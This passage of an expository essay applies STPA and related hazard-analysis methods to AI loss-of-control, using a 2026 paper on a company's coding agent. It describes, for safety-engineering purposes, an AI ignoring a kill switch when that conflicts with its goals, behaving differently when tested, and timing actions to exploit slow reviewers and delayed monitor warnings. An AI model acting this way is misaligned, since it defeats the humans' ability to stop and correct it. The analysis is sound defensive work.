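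One row of the table describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended. It obeys a command such as a kill switch only if obeying does not interfere with its own goals. The table lists this under a controller that withholds a command or applies it for the wrong length of time. Under Thomas's classes, it would be two scenarios. In the first, supervisors do not switch the AI off because they wrongly believe it has the intended goals, which better monitoring could prevent. In the second, they give the command and the AI continues anyway, so the system needs a switch that works whatever the AI does.

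The 2026 loss-of-control paper examines a more specific system, an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. In one of its unsafe control actions, the oversight team gives the kill command too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. This is the same type as the robot's late Stop command, and the paper gives two causes for it. The first is a controller scenario, in which the team sees the problem but its decision procedure takes too long. The second is a feedback scenario, in which a warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team.

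This part of STPA transfers well because neither scenario requires a theory of what goes on inside the model. The company could address both by giving one person on each shift the authority to stop the agent and by testing how quickly warnings arrive. The paper reports that STPA needed little adaptation.

The same study used two other methods, which found different kinds of problem. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks whether a written plan assigns every responsibility. The study applied it to AI developers' public documents and found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. The documents also gave someone authority to expand the use of a system before an audit, but gave nobody matching authority to reduce it. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how ordinary variations in work can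 combine. It showed that the agent's monitors review a session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the code.

The study also describes the dominant approach to finding hazards among AI developers as model-focused: they test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Most existing frameworks for loss of control likewise concentrate on faults in the model, such as deception. A model could pass every such test even if nobody read a warning about it, so a safety case that relied only on these tests would be like one for the robot that included the dust tests but nothing about the network.

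The researchers analyzed a generic company using safety frameworks, risk reports and other public material. A developer may have someone in charge of pausing its models without saying so publicly. The study therefore shows what outsiders cannot verify, and the developer's own staff would have to check each finding against the real controls. The researchers did not run a fault tree or an FMEA for comparison because they had already rejected those methods as unsuited to the problem.

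### When the controlled process can plan

Some of the robot's analysis would not apply to an AI agent. The robot's original deadline of 0.5 s came from a formula for speed and braking, but no such formula gives the time in which someone must stop a coding agent. The 2026 paper raises a 30-minute monitoring delay as a concern. An agent that ran one command every 10 seconds would run 180 in that time. Whether that delay is too long depends on what the commands do, and a single command could cause serious harm.

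Test evidence also becomes weaker if an AI can tell when people are testing it. Dust behaves the same way in a test as in operation, so 200 dust tests give some evidence about how the system will perform on later dusty days. The AI might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so 200 good results would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour at work than about its behaviour under test.

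A planning process can also bring bad conditions together. The robot's team could treat dust on a wet floor as a fairly rare coincidence. But an agent that benefits from a slow reviewer and a delayed warning could wait until both occurred, so assuming they were independent would underestimate the likelihood. The 2026 paper acknowledges this limit for the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best and not deliberately working around the controls.

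STPA handles this better because it does not need likelihoods, and an analyst can ask Leveson and Thomas's security questions with the AI itself as the adversary. But these questions are hard to answer, because nobody understands why a large neural network chooses one plan over another as well as a mechanical engineer understands what makes a lander's legs vibrate.

Barrett and colleagues compare the problem with that of a chief executive, who controls an organization of thousands that is more capable than any individual. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak because AI may differ from people in speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in how widely it can deceive. Their prompts do not cover several AIs working together or an AI that improves itself, and they say there can be no evidence yet about systems far more capable than today's.

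If an AI were impossible to control, no control structure would make it safe. Barrett and colleagues reply that drawing one could still help designers realise that the AI is uncontrollable and decide not to build it. That would be valuable, but it depends on designers recognising that a box labelled "human oversight" has no working command attached to it. Asking for a means of control, a source of feedback and a deadline at every arrow would help them more than the diagram itself.

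### Finding scenarios and preventing accidents

Identifying a new scenario prevents an accident only if the scenario could really happen, someone acts on it and the mitigation works. Most of the evidence establishes only the first of these conditions, or none of them. The CAA was still due to consider how to use the eVTOL findings when Elizebeth and colleagues wrote their paper. The 2026 loss-of-control paper states that it has not confirmed that its hazards occur in practice.

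Google's use of STPA to look for dangers in its software shows how hard the later links are to measure. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, says the company has adopted Leveson's accident model, while Google's own page says it is "exploring" the model. The article also says that failures had already become rarer as Google's services grew, thanks to established methods such as gradual releases and thorough incident reviews. If failures keep falling, it will be difficult to tell how much of the improvement comes from STPA.

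Serious accidents are also too rare for researchers to simply compare accident rates with and without STPA. Suppose a fleet of 50 warehouse robots injures someone once every 25 years and STPA halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,200 fleet-years of records with STPA and another 1,200 without it. They would have to follow 240 warehouses, each with a similar fleet, for ten years.

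A quicker test would use past incidents. Because 27 of the eVTOL gaps also affect helicopters, researchers could search helicopter incident reports for cases in which one of those gaps played a part. They should mix the 27 with an equal number of requirements that the rules already cover, without telling the people reading the reports which are which. If the gaps turned up more often than the covered requirements, that would suggest that STPA found weaknesses that matter in operation.

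A company can collect similar evidence from its own robots. Each time a robot comes too close to someone, the person who keeps the loss-scenario table can note whether the table already listed the cause. If eight of the first ten near misses match an existing row, the team is good at finding scenarios and needs better mitigations. If only two match, the team needs to change how it searches for scenarios.
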